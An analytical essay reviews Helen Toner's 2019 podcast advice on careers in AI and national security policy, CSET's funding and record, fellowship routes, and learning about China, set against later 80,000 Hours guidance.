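# Helen Toner's 2019 Advice on AI Policy Careers, CSET and Learning About China

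## The 2019 interview and the case for working at CSET

Helen Toner is an Australian researcher who works on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security. In 2019 she was Director of Strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that had opened at Georgetown University in Washington that January. On 17 July 2019 she appeared on episode 61 of the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that researches and advises on careers with a large social impact. *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) contains the full conversation. Robert Wiblin, the nonprofit's director of research, asked her what CSET was for, how people could get into the field and what she had learned in China.

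Toner had worked as a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, where she advised policymakers and other funders on AI. She then spent nine months in Beijing studying the Chinese AI scene, and by the time of the interview she had lived in Washington for about six months. She told Wiblin that she had never worked in the US government.

Before the interview began, Wiblin told listeners that CSET's biggest donor also supported 80,000 Hours. That donor was Open Philanthropy, Toner's old employer. These ties don't make her reasons bad, but they mean that 80,000 Hours' enthusiasm for this kind of work isn't independent evidence that CSET was a good idea.

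### How CSET began

CSET began with a grant of $55 million over five years, the largest Open Philanthropy had made. Open Philanthropy explained its reasons in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It thought that if AI research kept moving quickly, demands for government action would become more frequent, and the details of that action could matter enormously. It also thought national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and can feed an arms race. It wanted somebody to give those officials better advice.

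Toner's own account started with the demand for CSET's work. People in Washington have to cover many topics, and they struggle to tell good analysis from cliché on technical ones like AI. Jason Matheny led CSET, and he knew both the technology and CSET's intended readers because he had directed IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence. Georgetown also hosted CSET, which gave a six-month-old organisation a name that officials already respected.

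Toner described two research teams. The analysis team ran projects lasting several months, most of which would end in a long report and a shorter piece such as an op-ed. A new report is also a good excuse to ask an official for a meeting. The data science team collected published papers, investment figures, job postings and résumés. Its working hypothesis was that intelligence agencies overlook this information because anyone can get it.

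CSET's two main goals were to inform decisions directly and to train people who understood machine learning, could talk to an undersecretary of defense about that official's daily worries, and would later take government jobs. Because of the second goal, a job at CSET could be worth taking even if nobody acted on the reports.

### The argument for impact

Put together, Toner's answers make an argument with four steps:

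1. AI will change how armed forces and intelligence agencies work, and governments will respond to it whether or not anyone advises them well.
2. The officials who decide have very little time, and few of them know the technology.
3. A think tank has the time to turn a broad aim into specific options that an official can adopt.
4. Small changes in what decision-makers consider can make a real difference.

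She supported her claim about AI by comparing it to electricity, which changed communications, transport and supply chains far more than it changed weapons. She expected AI to spread through the military in the same gradual way, beginning with back-office systems. Her prediction has held up well. By 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with seven big technology companies to bring AI into classified military systems, and Toner commented on this to the press, according to her CSET profile.

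Visa rules were Toner's best example of what a think tank can add. She thought that, politics aside, the United States should obviously let in more AI scientists. The main obstacle is political, because any immigration bill in Congress tends to become a fight over the whole system. So a CSET fellow was looking for ways that agencies could, without new legislation, tweak the H-1B visa for skilled workers, the green card process, and the path from student status to permanent residence. Toner did not expect most of CSET's value to come from brilliant new ideas. An official who already wants to attract researchers may not have a free afternoon to find out which regulation to change, and a white paper with three concrete proposals solves that problem.

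In June 2019, Toner testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to examine the risks of engagement with China. The commissioners sent questions in advance, and these matched CSET's work so closely that she prepared by scrolling through her colleagues' draft reports and borrowing their answers.

Toner mainly told the commission that AI is a broad set of techniques, developed mostly in the open, and that treating it like a rocket to be locked inside US borders would lead to bad policy. She argued that heavy restrictions would fail to contain the research and would drive researchers abroad. She suggested replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" to check whether a sentence still makes sense. She also argued that the United States was well placed to win the competition for talent unless it gave up its advantage. In her written testimony, she read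 a chart of inventors' migration as showing a net loss of around 50,000 for China and a net gain of around 190,000 for the United States. The chart covered patent holders, and she could only guess that AI researchers followed the same pattern.

To illustrate her claim about small changes, Toner used the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. As she remembered a passage in Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson, Robert Kennedy, then attorney general, significantly influenced the decisions because he was thinking about civilians more than the others in the room were. She called the example grandiose and said such a chance comes once in many lifetimes.

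Kennedy's story is also a worse fit for CSET than the visa case. He was the president's brother and was in the room. His story is a decent reason to take a government job and bring unusual concerns to it, but a much weaker reason to write reports at a university and hope the right person reads them.

### Can anyone predict what policy advice will do?

Wiblin said the pushback he heard most often came from people who doubt that anyone can reliably improve policy on such a complicated topic. An adviser might understand the immediate effects of a recommendation but have no idea what those effects will lead to. Perhaps even a very smart person who knows the system well can't tell what would help rather than hurt.

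Toner conceded much of this. She thought it was a strong argument against grand plans that need many actors to do many things in sequence, and she agreed that a coordinated national AI strategy would be risky even if someone could get the government to carry it out. CSET had a more modest goal. Agencies were going to act anyway, on issues such as self-driving cars and foreign students, and CSET hoped to ground those actions in a better understanding of the technology.

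This answer is only partial, because small nudges also have distant effects, and those may not be good. But the reply still works when advising is compared with doing nothing. If an agency is going to write the rule anyway, an adviser doesn't need to foresee everything. The advice only has to be better than whatever the agency would have relied on otherwise, which in 2019 was often not much.

The comparison fails when the advice itself prompts the action. Open Philanthropy worried that CSET, which it was funding through a grant, could draw attention to AI and security and so bring on regulation too early, doing harm. It also worried that AI was still too poorly understood for anyone to give useful advice. It went ahead because it makes what it calls "hits-based" bets, which need to succeed only occasionally.

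Unlike a foundation, which can spread such bets over many grants, a person has only one career. Toner said that someone can look for work with frequent chances to make slight improvements, or can prepare for an important moment that will probably never come. She said people who choose the second will most likely look back and feel that they didn't accomplish much, even if the chance was worth taking at the time.

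### CSET's record since 2019

CSET has certainly been busy. In its annual report for 2023, CSET (2023) counted 63 full-time staff, more than 600 engagements with decision-makers and eight testimonies in the year. Those numbers measure effort. The more interesting claims concern what officials did with the work, and most of them come from CSET itself:

- Its early research on semiconductor supply chains laid "part of the groundwork" for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises American chipmaking.
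- The National AI Advisory Committee, a federal advisory body, cited CSET heavily in its first report in May 2023 and highlighted its recommendations on immigration.
- A 2025 study of nearly 3,000 Chinese defense contract awards informed congressional oversight of chip exports to China, according to CSET (2026) in its latest annual report.

The immigration item comes closest to testing Toner's visa example. CSET's specific options did reach people whose job was to advise the government, as she had hoped, but an advisory committee's endorsement does not by itself change a visa rule. The semiconductor claim is plausible and modestly worded, but many people and organizations influence a law of that size, and nobody can say how different it would have looked without CSET.

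It is easier to see where CSET's people went. In 2021 CSET announced that Matheny was joining the Biden administration, with posts at the White House science office and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. Tarun Chhabra, a former senior fellow, became the council's senior director for technology. Ben Buchanan, another senior fellow, also joined the council and later became White House Special Advisor for AI, according to his introduction in a transcript published by The Cipher Brief (2024).

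These impressive jobs are weak evidence of what CSET does for a newcomer, because Matheny had run a government agency before CSET existed and Buchanan was already a Georgetown professor with a book on cybersecurity. Junior staff who moved up would be better evidence. In its third-birthday report, CSET said that many alumni had taken important policy positions "at all levels of government". That fits the training goal, although some would surely have got there anyway.

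Open Philanthropy had written that it would need to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left. He left in March 2021, and that August it recommended another $38.9 million, on top of $8 million in January. Dewey Murdick, who took over from Matheny, called the later funding a "huge tangible validation" in The Hoya's *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*. The funding shows that the donor was satisfied, but not that CSET affected policy.

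Open Philanthropy's funding of CSET drew criticism. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny brought Buchanan into the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets the government borrow staff from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all of CSET's funds at the time and got most of its own from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in the AI company Anthropic. Buchanan then helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep such limits. In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz had complained that borrowed AI staff might be shaping policy for their organisations' funders.

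Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He added that President Trump had used the same hiring law for AI experts. The Washington Examiner granted that these ties don't prove that donors dictated anyone's views, and all its evidence concerns personal connections and funding. The chip limits are also a policy that people worried about China might favour without prompting from an investor.

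Still, the complaint has some merit. One foundation paid for almost all of an institution that planned from the start to supply the government with staff. Donors can gain a lot of influence that way without giving any instructions, by choosing which people and concerns to back. Anyone convinced by Toner's argument for impact should expect this influence, because she argues that such people change what governments do.

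CSET no longer depends on a single foundation. It named Google.org and the investor Craig Falls as its largest donors of 2025, with smaller gifts from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and from Apple and the chipmaker Nvidia. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving that November, is not on the list. Some of the new donors have a direct commercial interest in AI and chip policy, though Nvidia's gift was under $15,000, too small to make much of.

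### What CSET works on now

In 2019 Wiblin asked whether CSET thought about machine learning systems that could reason generally and learn new tasks as people do. Toner said this was interesting to read about on weekends but not "in our wheelhouse". CSET wanted to help with decisions coming up soon, and Washington had what she called a healthy skepticism about the idea.

General-purpose AI is now part of CSET's regular work. In the summer of 2025 CSET held a closed workshop on AI systems that automate AI research, and it has published on agents, which carry out complicated goals on their own. For 2026 it planned more work on the security and governance of the most advanced AI, alongside studies of what the Chinese military is trying to buy and how the United States can use AI in its security missions. Toner had said from the beginning that CSET would follow what policymakers needed, so the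 change fits the plan. But it also means that CSET's early work mostly left aside the kind of AI that came to matter most.

Open Philanthropy, which funded CSET, hoped it would loosen Washington's fixation on technological superiority. That hope looks less secure, because in 2025 CSET called its first spring symposium *How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition*. The title is weak evidence, and CSET's research on AI failures and safety standards points the other way. But a think tank that chooses its topics by listening to officials will probably pick up some of their preoccupations.

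Toner stayed at CSET while taking a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown. She was on the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, when it fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. She became CSET's Interim Executive Director on 2 September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*. She still held the interim title when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 April 2026. Her CSET profile, which has entries up to August 2026, now lists her as Executive Director.

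## How to enter AI and national security policy

In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Toner said AI and security was hard to break into because there weren't many jobs specifically on the subject, but easy in another way because very few people knew both machine learning and national security well. She expected the number of jobs to grow, and said someone with a strong security background who was also thoughtful about AI would then be "a really strong candidate".

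Toner didn't think AI and national security policy work required much knowledge of machine learning. She described her own knowledge as "advanced beginner" level, which was useful because it was often more than most other people in the room had.

### Jobs and competition since 2019

When the interview came out, 80,000 Hours' job board listed 70 jobs in AI strategy and governance, a much wider category than AI and national security. The number has very probably grown since, though the evidence is indirect. CSET is bigger, and several fellowships that Toner didn't mention now bring people into the field.

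80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from November 2025, also makes both parts of her claim, saying that demand for capable people is growing rapidly and that too few of them have both technical and policy expertise. It gives no numbers for these judgements, and 80,000 Hours tries to steer people into this work, so they deserve somewhat less weight.

Jobs can also be hard to get despite the shortage of skilled people. 80,000 Hours first published *Working in US AI policy* in 2019, six months before the interview. The version now online, revised in July 2023, reports that senior people in government and at top AI labs struggle to find qualified AI staff, but warns that jobs at Washington think tanks are usually very competitive. An office can badly need someone who understands AI and still have many applicants for a single vacancy.

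Some of the best routes take very few people. TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, had 14 fellows in 2025. It hoped to recruit 20 for 2026 but ended up with 15, according to its *Where They're Serving*.

Knowing slightly more about AI than everyone else is probably less of an advantage now than when Toner spoke. Six months after her talk, Horowitz and Kahn (2020), in *The AI Literacy Gap Hobbling American Officialdom*, treated officials' weak grasp of AI as a serious handicap. By late 2026, officials could take the *U.S. AI Policy Program*, a 12-week course from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) for people already working in the US government and at think tanks. A newcomer who has taken one online course should now expect to meet colleagues who have done the same.

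### Toner's steps and her reasons

Toner first suggested taking an online course in the technical details of machine learning, on a site such as Coursera. She said people in Washington took her seriously partly because she could explain why she held an opinion about AI and why something they had heard elsewhere was less sound. A basic course doesn't make someone a specialist, though, and CSET was still trying to hire one. In the meantime, it asked two outside fellows at top AI labs to catch its silly mistakes.

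She also wanted people to "marinate" in national security by learning military history and current operations and policy, because any field looks simpler from outside. Officials get as frustrated when a newcomer announces that "the Department of Defense should" do something as technical people do when Washington talks about "AI" as if it were one thing. Newcomers are far more useful when they know how a decision gets made and suggest a specific way it could go differently.

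Toner gave cybersecurity as an example of a neighbouring field to specialise in, because it already had more positions and a more established community. A person could build a career there and move when AI jobs opened up. 80,000 Hours now gives a broader version of this advice. *Many AI policy careers won't matter*, its February 2026 post, says that most entry-level policy jobs won't focus on AI, so beginners should look instead for career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, connections and reputation that make a person more useful later. Its November 2025 guide adds that anyone who expects the big decisions on AI within three to five years should start working on AI sooner.

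Toner said that anyone serious about working in AI and national security policy would need a graduate degree of some kind. She was about to start her own master's in security studies, and she also recommended law school and the international relations master's at Johns Hopkins. She thought the value of a PhD depended on the job.

80,000 Hours agrees with Toner about law and policy degrees, but it now advises against starting a PhD. A doctorate can take six years or more, and 80,000 Hours thinks the benefit is usually small outside academia and a few technical niches. Unlike Toner, it also makes an exception for congressional jobs, many of which require only a bachelor's degree. A strong performer there can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. Prestige matters too, though how much depends on the president. By 80,000 Hours' figures, 41% of mid- and senior-level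 White House staff had Ivy League degrees under Biden, compared with 21% in Trump's first term.

In 2019, CSET was mainly hiring research fellows, who would each lead a project for a few months and then start another. Toner wanted people fairly early in their careers, with a graduate degree and a couple of years of research experience. She especially liked candidates from security studies but also welcomed those from economics, law, history or international relations. Candidates needed an interest in national security policy and a willingness to think technically, but a casual background knowledge of AI was enough.

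For people who weren't ready for such a job, Toner suggested enrolling in graduate school and looking for summer internships. She admitted that interns often do unexciting work, such as going to events and taking notes, but said they meet people and see how things work. 80,000 Hours says much the same about congressional internships, where the dull work is answering phones.

The last skill she picked out was getting agreement from people who want different things. Someone writing a policy document has to know who must sign off on it and what each of those people cares about. Members of Congress care about re-election, for example, and officials in each agency have their own goals. Toner thought this skill made a huge difference to whether a person could have an impact in government. In its 2026 review of these jobs, *AI policy in the US government*, 80,000 Hours treats political and relationship-building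 skills as equal in importance to subject expertise. It says that it is not unusual for someone trying to enter a new field in Washington to have 20 to 30 informal coffee chats.

### Does any government job help?

Toner had noticed a real difference between people who had worked in an agency and people who hadn't. When Wiblin asked whether any role in the US government would therefore help, even one with little connection to technology and security, she said this was "basically right". Her one caveat was that people should check with somebody who knows the field, because some jobs make a person look like a poor fit for others.

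In its 2026 review, 80,000 Hours generally advises people who want to influence AI policy against starting in a low-level civil service job, because reaching a senior post usually takes a long time. It makes an exception for people who already have a lot of career capital from elsewhere. The 2023 revision had already discouraged entry-level jobs in the executive branch and recommended getting a law or master's degree first to start at a higher level.

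Toner and 80,000 Hours disagree partly because Toner was thinking about what a person learns in a job, while 80,000 Hours is thinking about how quickly they rise. A junior post does teach how an agency works, and slow promotion hardly matters to someone who plans to spend two years there and then write about policy at a think tank, so Toner's answer is fine for them. 80,000 Hours is probably right for someone who wants to make decisions inside the government.

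There is also usually a better junior job than one at a federal agency. In 2023, 80,000 Hours preferred work as a congressional staffer to a graduate-entry federal job, arguing that staffers learn more and make better connections. Work as a staffer gives a beginner most of what Toner valued without the slow promotions. An agency job shouldn't be the first choice, but it still looks better than waiting outside government for the perfect opening.

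Advice on working for the Department of Defense is mixed. When Wiblin asked Toner about Americans going straight into government agencies, the intelligence services or the military, she called it a great idea. In 2023, 80,000 Hours advised against joining the military as a way into AI policy, because there are many ranks to climb and the early years have nothing to do with AI. In November 2025 it listed Defense among the promising departments, but in the 2026 review it warned of "significant potential for harm" there and said it hadn't recommended many Defense jobs. Anyone considering national security work will have to judge that risk for themselves, since the guidance doesn't settle it.

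### Parties, timing and the states

Toner gave no advice about political parties, but 80,000 Hours now gives a lot. Jobs in Congress are almost always partisan, and people rarely switch parties. Political appointees in the executive branch usually leave when the White House changes hands. Even a donation to a candidate can tie someone to a party, so students can rule themselves out of some jobs years before applying. Career civil servants are formally nonpartisan, although 80,000 Hours notes that some analysts think political vetting is starting to affect their hiring under Trump.

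The later guides also emphasise "policy windows", short periods when an issue becomes urgent and the law can change fast. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. When COVID-19 spread, people who had worked on biosecurity for years became trusted advisers almost overnight. Someone who starts learning a subject when the window opens is probably too late. This is close to Toner's idea of preparing for an important moment that may never come.

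When Helen Toner was asked how to get people in Washington to take her seriously, she began with "get older" and joked that every birthday was now good for her career. That advice suits someone with thirty years to build a career. For people who expect the decisive choices about AI within a few years, 80,000 Hours recommends short or part-time master's degrees, fellowships and congressional jobs.

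Toner's advice didn't mention state governments. They often move faster than Congress, their jobs are less competitive, and their staffs have so little technical knowledge that one capable hire can matter a lot. In September 2025 California adopted SB 53, which protects whistleblowers at leading AI companies and requires large developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes. New York has since enacted a similar law. But the federal government could undo much of this. In June 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on certain state AI laws, and that December President Trump signed an executive order meant to weaken them. States also don't run the armed forces or control chip exports, so they suit someone interested in AI policy generally better than someone set on national security.

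### Which fellowships still run

Toner recommended fellowships to people with a scientific or technical background, especially a PhD, because these programmes put them straight into policy jobs. In its 2023 revision 80,000 Hours ranked prestigious government fellowships second among the routes into the field, behind a policy or research job at a top AI lab. It has since added that fellows can skip many of the hurdles in federal hiring, which is slow and opaque. Both programmes that Toner named still exist, and there are other options:

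- The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) places doctoral-level scientists and experienced engineers in government for a year. According to AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026), its 2025–26 class had 148 fellows, with 102 in the executive branch and 38 in Congress. Six of those in Congress belonged to a special AI group. Applications for 2026–27 opened in September 2025, as Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025) announced.
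- TechCongress has closed applications for January 2027 and will next open them in summer 2027, for a start in January 2028. In TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*, it reports that about a third of its 95 fellows so far have stayed in government. Another third went to think tanks and civil society groups, and the rest returned to industry in more policy-oriented jobs.
- The Horizon Fellowship was recruiting in July 2026 for the executive branch, Congress and think tanks, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Its junior fellows can go only to think tanks. A separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship sends experienced people to executive branch offices as quickly as possible.
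- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, offers mentored projects through IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, which takes people from a wide variety of backgrounds.

Other programmes have been less reliable. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, paused and then resumed selection for their 12-week fellowship in 2026. They took no new applications in that cycle, according to the National Academies' *The Christine Mirzayan Science and Technology Policy Graduate Fellowship Program*. 80,000 Hours still lists the Presidential Management Fellowship, which President Trump ordered closed in February 2025, so its status is worth checking before planning around it.

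### How far Toner's advice generalises

Toner was open about the limits of her advice. After explaining how to win agreement inside the government, she said she would like to gain that skill herself, because she hadn't worked there. Her own career also didn't follow the path she recommended. She had a senior job at CSET before she began the graduate degree she told others they would need. She had helped set up the think tank with funding from her former employer, an opportunity few people get.

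Toner's advice is most reliable on what she saw directly, such as what CSET looked for and how former officials differed from other colleagues. 80,000 Hours has better sources on government careers. When it announced the original article in 2019, it said it had spoken with three senior US officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, three congressional staffers and several outside advisers. Where the two conflict over junior government jobs, 80,000 Hours' view should probably count for more.

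Agreement between Toner and 80,000 Hours is weaker evidence than it seems, because 80,000 Hours thanks her for conversations and comments on that article, and in the interview she sent listeners to its guides for details about degrees. The estimates are also rough. 80,000 Hours argued that around 200 people should enter the field, and assumed that a typical entrant has about a 10% chance of reaching a senior position. It thinks the median person working on AI policy will have little social impact, but recommends the path because a few may have a great deal.

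### An American with a science PhD

Suppose an American has just finished a five-year PhD in physics and wants to work on AI and national security. They have already spent the years a doctorate takes, so the later warnings against PhDs don't apply. They need to take the machine learning course, if their research didn't involve any machine learning, and read a good deal about defence, but they don't need a second degree.

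A fellowship is the obvious way in. TechCongress's *Congressional Innovation Fellowship* takes people with two to six years of experience, counts graduate study towards that, and requires no government background. It pays $6,500 a month. But AAAS looks like the better fit for this person because most of its fellows go to the executive branch. AAAS's *STPF Program Managers* lists Defense, Homeland Security and State among the agencies for 2026–27. In its February 2026 post, 80,000 Hours also judged that technical expertise matters more in federal agencies and think tanks than in most congressional jobs.

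If AAAS keeps to its September opening, the physicist could apply to both programmes in the second half of 2027. Before then, they have enough time to take the course, write something public about AI policy and have those coffee chats. They should also apply to think tanks, because a programme with 15 places is too small to rely on.

### A non-citizen in Toner's position

In 2019 Toner was an Australian applying for US permanent residence (a green card), so two of the routes she recommended, government experience and TechCongress, were closed to her. Most federal jobs still require citizenship, as do security clearances. TechCongress takes only citizens and people covered by DACA, a programme for those who came to the US as children without legal status. 80,000 Hours told non-Americans in 2019 that some of the best long-term US positions "won't be open to you", but by 2023 it had softened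 this to say that such jobs may be much harder to get.

Think tanks are the main opening, as they were for Toner, and many hire non-citizens. A green card also makes some congressional jobs possible, though they are harder for green card holders to get than for citizens. Non-citizens without a green card also need permission to work. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* paid $21,000 for three months but did not sponsor visas. Some employers do, at least for senior people. Open Philanthropy's *(Senior) Policy Advisor*, an undated advertisement for a job in Washington, offered visa sponsorship for eligible candidates and a starting package of about $184,000.

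Whether this path is a good choice depends on whether the person needs to work in government. Toner has built a successful career at a think tank, and someone who would be content with that can reasonably follow her. Someone whose plan requires working inside a US agency is relying on becoming a citizen before the decisions they care about are made. They should compare that with working where they are already eligible. Toner suggested Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence to people interested in British policy, and 80,000 Hours suggests the UK civil service.

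## How to learn about China, and whether to specialise in it

Toner's nine months in Beijing began as a break from Open Philanthropy. She was a research affiliate of GovAI, which was then at Oxford University, and the job in Washington came up while she was away. She hadn't planned her time in China as a career step, though it turned out to help her career.

### What Toner learned in Beijing

Toner had taught herself Chinese for two or three years before she went to China. She said she arrived with a decent vocabulary "in theory" but very little practice talking to anyone. At first she wanted to pause people for a minute to work out what they had said, then take another minute to compose a reply. The difficulty wore off after a month or two. She studied Chinese for 20 hours a week, and by the end she could manage most everyday conversations, though professional settings were harder. At a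 couple of conferences she got the gist of what Chinese participants were saying to each other and could add simple remarks, but she couldn't have given a talk.

Toner told Wiblin she felt "in no way qualified to call myself an expert on China". But she had picked up a sense of how people regarded the technology companies, what they tended not to talk about, and how censorship worked. She had also found writers on China she thought were worth reading. That may have been the most lasting benefit, because she could keep following them from Washington.

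Toner had a reason beyond politeness to refuse the title. 80,000 Hours thinks that even a general understanding of Chinese language and culture probably takes at least a year of living in China.

### Her advice on the language

Toner recommended learning the basics of the language at home and then living in China. People who arrive knowing none of it waste their first weeks on "hello" and "how are you", which they could have learned anywhere. But people who only study in classrooms learn stock answers to stock questions and never really converse.

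Wiblin said he was usually sceptical about learning languages, because about 90% of people seem to give up before they get any value from it. Toner said that before starting, people should ask whether they are likely to have at least six months, and ideally longer, to spend in the country within the next few years. She would have stayed for at least two years if Chinese had been her main focus. She gave similar advice about history and politics, which she said people should also start studying at home. She thought the best option was to study a subject in Chinese at a Chinese university, but her own Chinese wasn't good enough for that.

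The test is a good one because Chinese takes so long to learn. *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, a 2018 guide that 80,000 Hours has since edited, estimates that English speakers need about four times as long to learn Chinese as most European languages. It puts conversational fluency at 6 to 18 months of full-time study, and the formal written language at several years. Toner's progress roughly fits these estimates. Someone in Washington with only evenings free and no prospect of a long stay in China would probably do better spending those evenings on machine learning.

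Translation software has weakened the case for learning to read Chinese more than the case for learning to speak it, which 80,000 Hours bases on making friends and showing interest in the country. Much of what Toner learned in China came from being around people, and she would have missed it if she had stayed in California and used a good translation app.

### Ways to study there

Toner enrolled in a semester-by-semester university language programme with almost no admission requirements. It cost about $2,000 a semester and qualified her for a student visa. 80,000 Hours puts such courses at $300 to $500 a month, and living in Beijing or Shanghai at about $1,200 a month. At those rates, six months costs roughly $10,000 before flights, and perhaps half that in a city such as Wuhan. The figures seem to date from around 2018, so current costs are probably higher.

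Benjamin Todd, who co-wrote the guide, thinks he learned Chinese two or three times faster than is typical. He tried to speak only Chinese, spent as much time as possible in one-to-one conversation, and drilled common words with a flashcard app.

Toner also mentioned two one-year master's programmes in Beijing, the Schwarzman Scholarship at Tsinghua University and the Yenching Academy at Peking University. She said Schwarzman had a reputation for insularity, so its students should make an effort to meet people outside the programme. 80,000 Hours adds that Yenching offers more humanities courses and that both are extremely competitive. Toner suggested Middlebury College in Vermont for intensive language teaching, during which students pledge to speak only Chinese.

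These routes still seem to be open, although applicants should check each one. 80,000 Hours was recommending both master's programmes in September 2026. Peter Boehm, a Middlebury student, spent five months of 2026 on exchange at Capital Normal University in Beijing, according to *Fewer US students are studying in China* (2026).

### How many Americans still go

Few other Americans were studying in China when Boehm was there. Open Doors' *Country and Area Facts and Figures 2025* (2026), from the main annual count of student exchanges, lists 11,639 Americans studying in China in 2018–19, the academic year that ended just before Toner's interview. The number fell to 211 during the pandemic and had recovered only to 1,749 by 2023–24, 85% below the 2018–19 figure. Open Doors counts study for academic credit, so it probably misses people who, like Toner, sign up for a language course on their own.

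Americans are still interested in studying abroad. *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (Childs, 2026) reports that nearly 314,000 of them did so in 2024–25, up 5% in a year, with record numbers in Taiwan. The PIE News' *US to face "critical shortage" of expertise on China* (2026) describes a study by the US-China Education Trust, a nonprofit, that helps to explain why China is different. Many universities never reopened their programmes in China after the pandemic, or moved them to Taiwan. The federal government cut funding for exchanges such as Fulbright, and students worry that a stay in China might hurt their chances of getting a security clearance later.

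The trust predicts a "critical shortage" of first-hand expertise within a decade, as today's specialists retire. Its director, Rosie Levine, said the government already can't hire enough Americans with experience of China. The trust has a reason to stress the shortage, because it wants the government to pay for more exchanges, but the enrolment figures support its prediction. Toner admitted in 2019 that modest knowledge of China helped her career partly because most people in Washington had less. That advantage has probably grown since then.

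China is trying to reverse the decline. On a state visit to Washington in 2026, President Xi Jinping invited 100,000 young Americans to China for study and exchanges over five years, according to *Should young Americans study in China?* (2026). This averages 20,000 a year, but the total includes short visits, and a two-week tour would fall far short of Toner's test.

### The "China specialist"

In February 2018 Todd and Brian Tse, a researcher who had studied at Tsinghua, added "China specialist" to 80,000 Hours' list of priority career paths. They were writing mainly for people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to find the best ways of doing good. They argued that China mattered to nearly every problem the movement cared about, from pandemics to AI, and that the movement's organisations struggled to find anyone who understood both China and effective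 altruism.

Their guide calls for at least ten such people within a few years, each with three or more years of studying the relevant topics or living in China. Its example split is four on AI, two on biological risks, two on foreign relations and one on another area, which adds up to only nine. To reach ten, it suggests that 30 or more people seriously try the path. It recommends the work most to people who are interested in China and have a talent for humanities research, and suggests that those with strong quantitative skills work directly on AI or biological risks.

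When Wiblin raised the idea of specialising in China with Toner in 2019, she said learning about the country was very valuable, but she didn't love the label because it implied that a person could "just kind of specialize in China". She preferred people to choose an angle as well, such as China's politics, economy or military policy, though she conceded that some jobs depend entirely on understanding China. Wiblin replied that the label grouped many different paths together, and admitted that this made it hard to advise anyone on what to do next.

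The two sides were closer than the exchange suggests, since the guide also asks for knowledge of both China and a global problem. They differed more on how much experience of China a person needs. Todd and Tse wanted years of immersion, while Toner had managed with nine months and treated China as an addition to her work on AI and security.

There is a decent case for learning about China in depth, and the guide's best evidence for it comes from translation. The first Chinese translation of "effective altruism" implied great self-sacrifice and sounded like a political ideology, which is a disadvantage in a one-party state. One possible translation of "existential risk" was very close to the name of a computer game. Expertise in pandemics or machine learning wouldn't help anyone spot these problems.

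But Toner later gave an example that supports her side. In another interview with Wiblin, recorded in September 2025, she described the talks on AI that American and Chinese officials had held in Geneva the year before. The United States sent some of its best AI policy people, while China, by her account, sent its America specialists, who "knew almost nothing about AI". She thought the talks went neither terribly nor well, and took the choice of delegates as a sign that Beijing didn't see AI as a priority. Country expertise was of little use there without knowledge of AI, and an American who had spent three years only on Chinese history and language would have been just as lost.

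### 80,000 Hours' narrower path

80,000 Hours published a separate review of one part of this field in 2022. In 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance*, which it had updated by September 2026, it drops pandemics and farming and names jobs to aim for:

- AI safety research at Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, or at university labs such as Peking University's. It advises getting a strong research record first, in any country.
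- Governance research at Chinese universities and think tanks, most of which have government ties. The strongest candidates have degrees from top Chinese universities, and Chinese citizenship matters more here than elsewhere.
- Policy work at AI companies, either inside China or in a Western company that needs to understand Chinese researchers and officials.
- Analysis of Chinese AI at think tanks such as CSET and the Carnegie Endowment. Mandarin helps, as does a degree in international relations, China studies or security studies.
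- Research at independent groups such as GovAI, technical work on how AI systems and people can cooperate, and translation of AI documents.

This mostly answers Toner's question about what a China specialist should specialise in, but it answers Wiblin's worry about the next step less well. A Westerner with Toner's level of Chinese can't realistically expect to get the governance jobs in China, and the openings elsewhere are uncertain. 80,000 Hours doesn't know how many jobs at Western AI companies involve China, or whether the independent groups have room for full-time China staff, and it warns that full-time translation work is hard to find. Think tanks are therefore the clearest target, but "China and AI" is a broad subject even there, and Toner would presumably still tell an applicant to pick something narrower, like military procurement or chips.

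80,000 Hours rates this path "sometimes recommended", meaning that it will be the best option for some people whose personal fit is especially good. In July 2026 it gave the broader 2018 guide the higher rating of "recommended". It says it looked into the AI path only briefly and the broader one in more depth, so the ratings may differ more because of when and how it did the research than because it concluded that the broader path is better.

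The review's estimate of the size of the field is also rough. Its guess was that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide worked full-time on AI governance, and that under 10% of them were trying to improve coordination between China and the West. That implies fewer than 100 people, but the review gives the total as "around 100 people" as of 2021. The 10% was based on two organisations where 3 of 60 staff, or 5%, worked on China in October 2021, which would make the total nearer 50. The field has grown since, so neither number is a reliable estimate for 2026, though the work could easily still be short of people.

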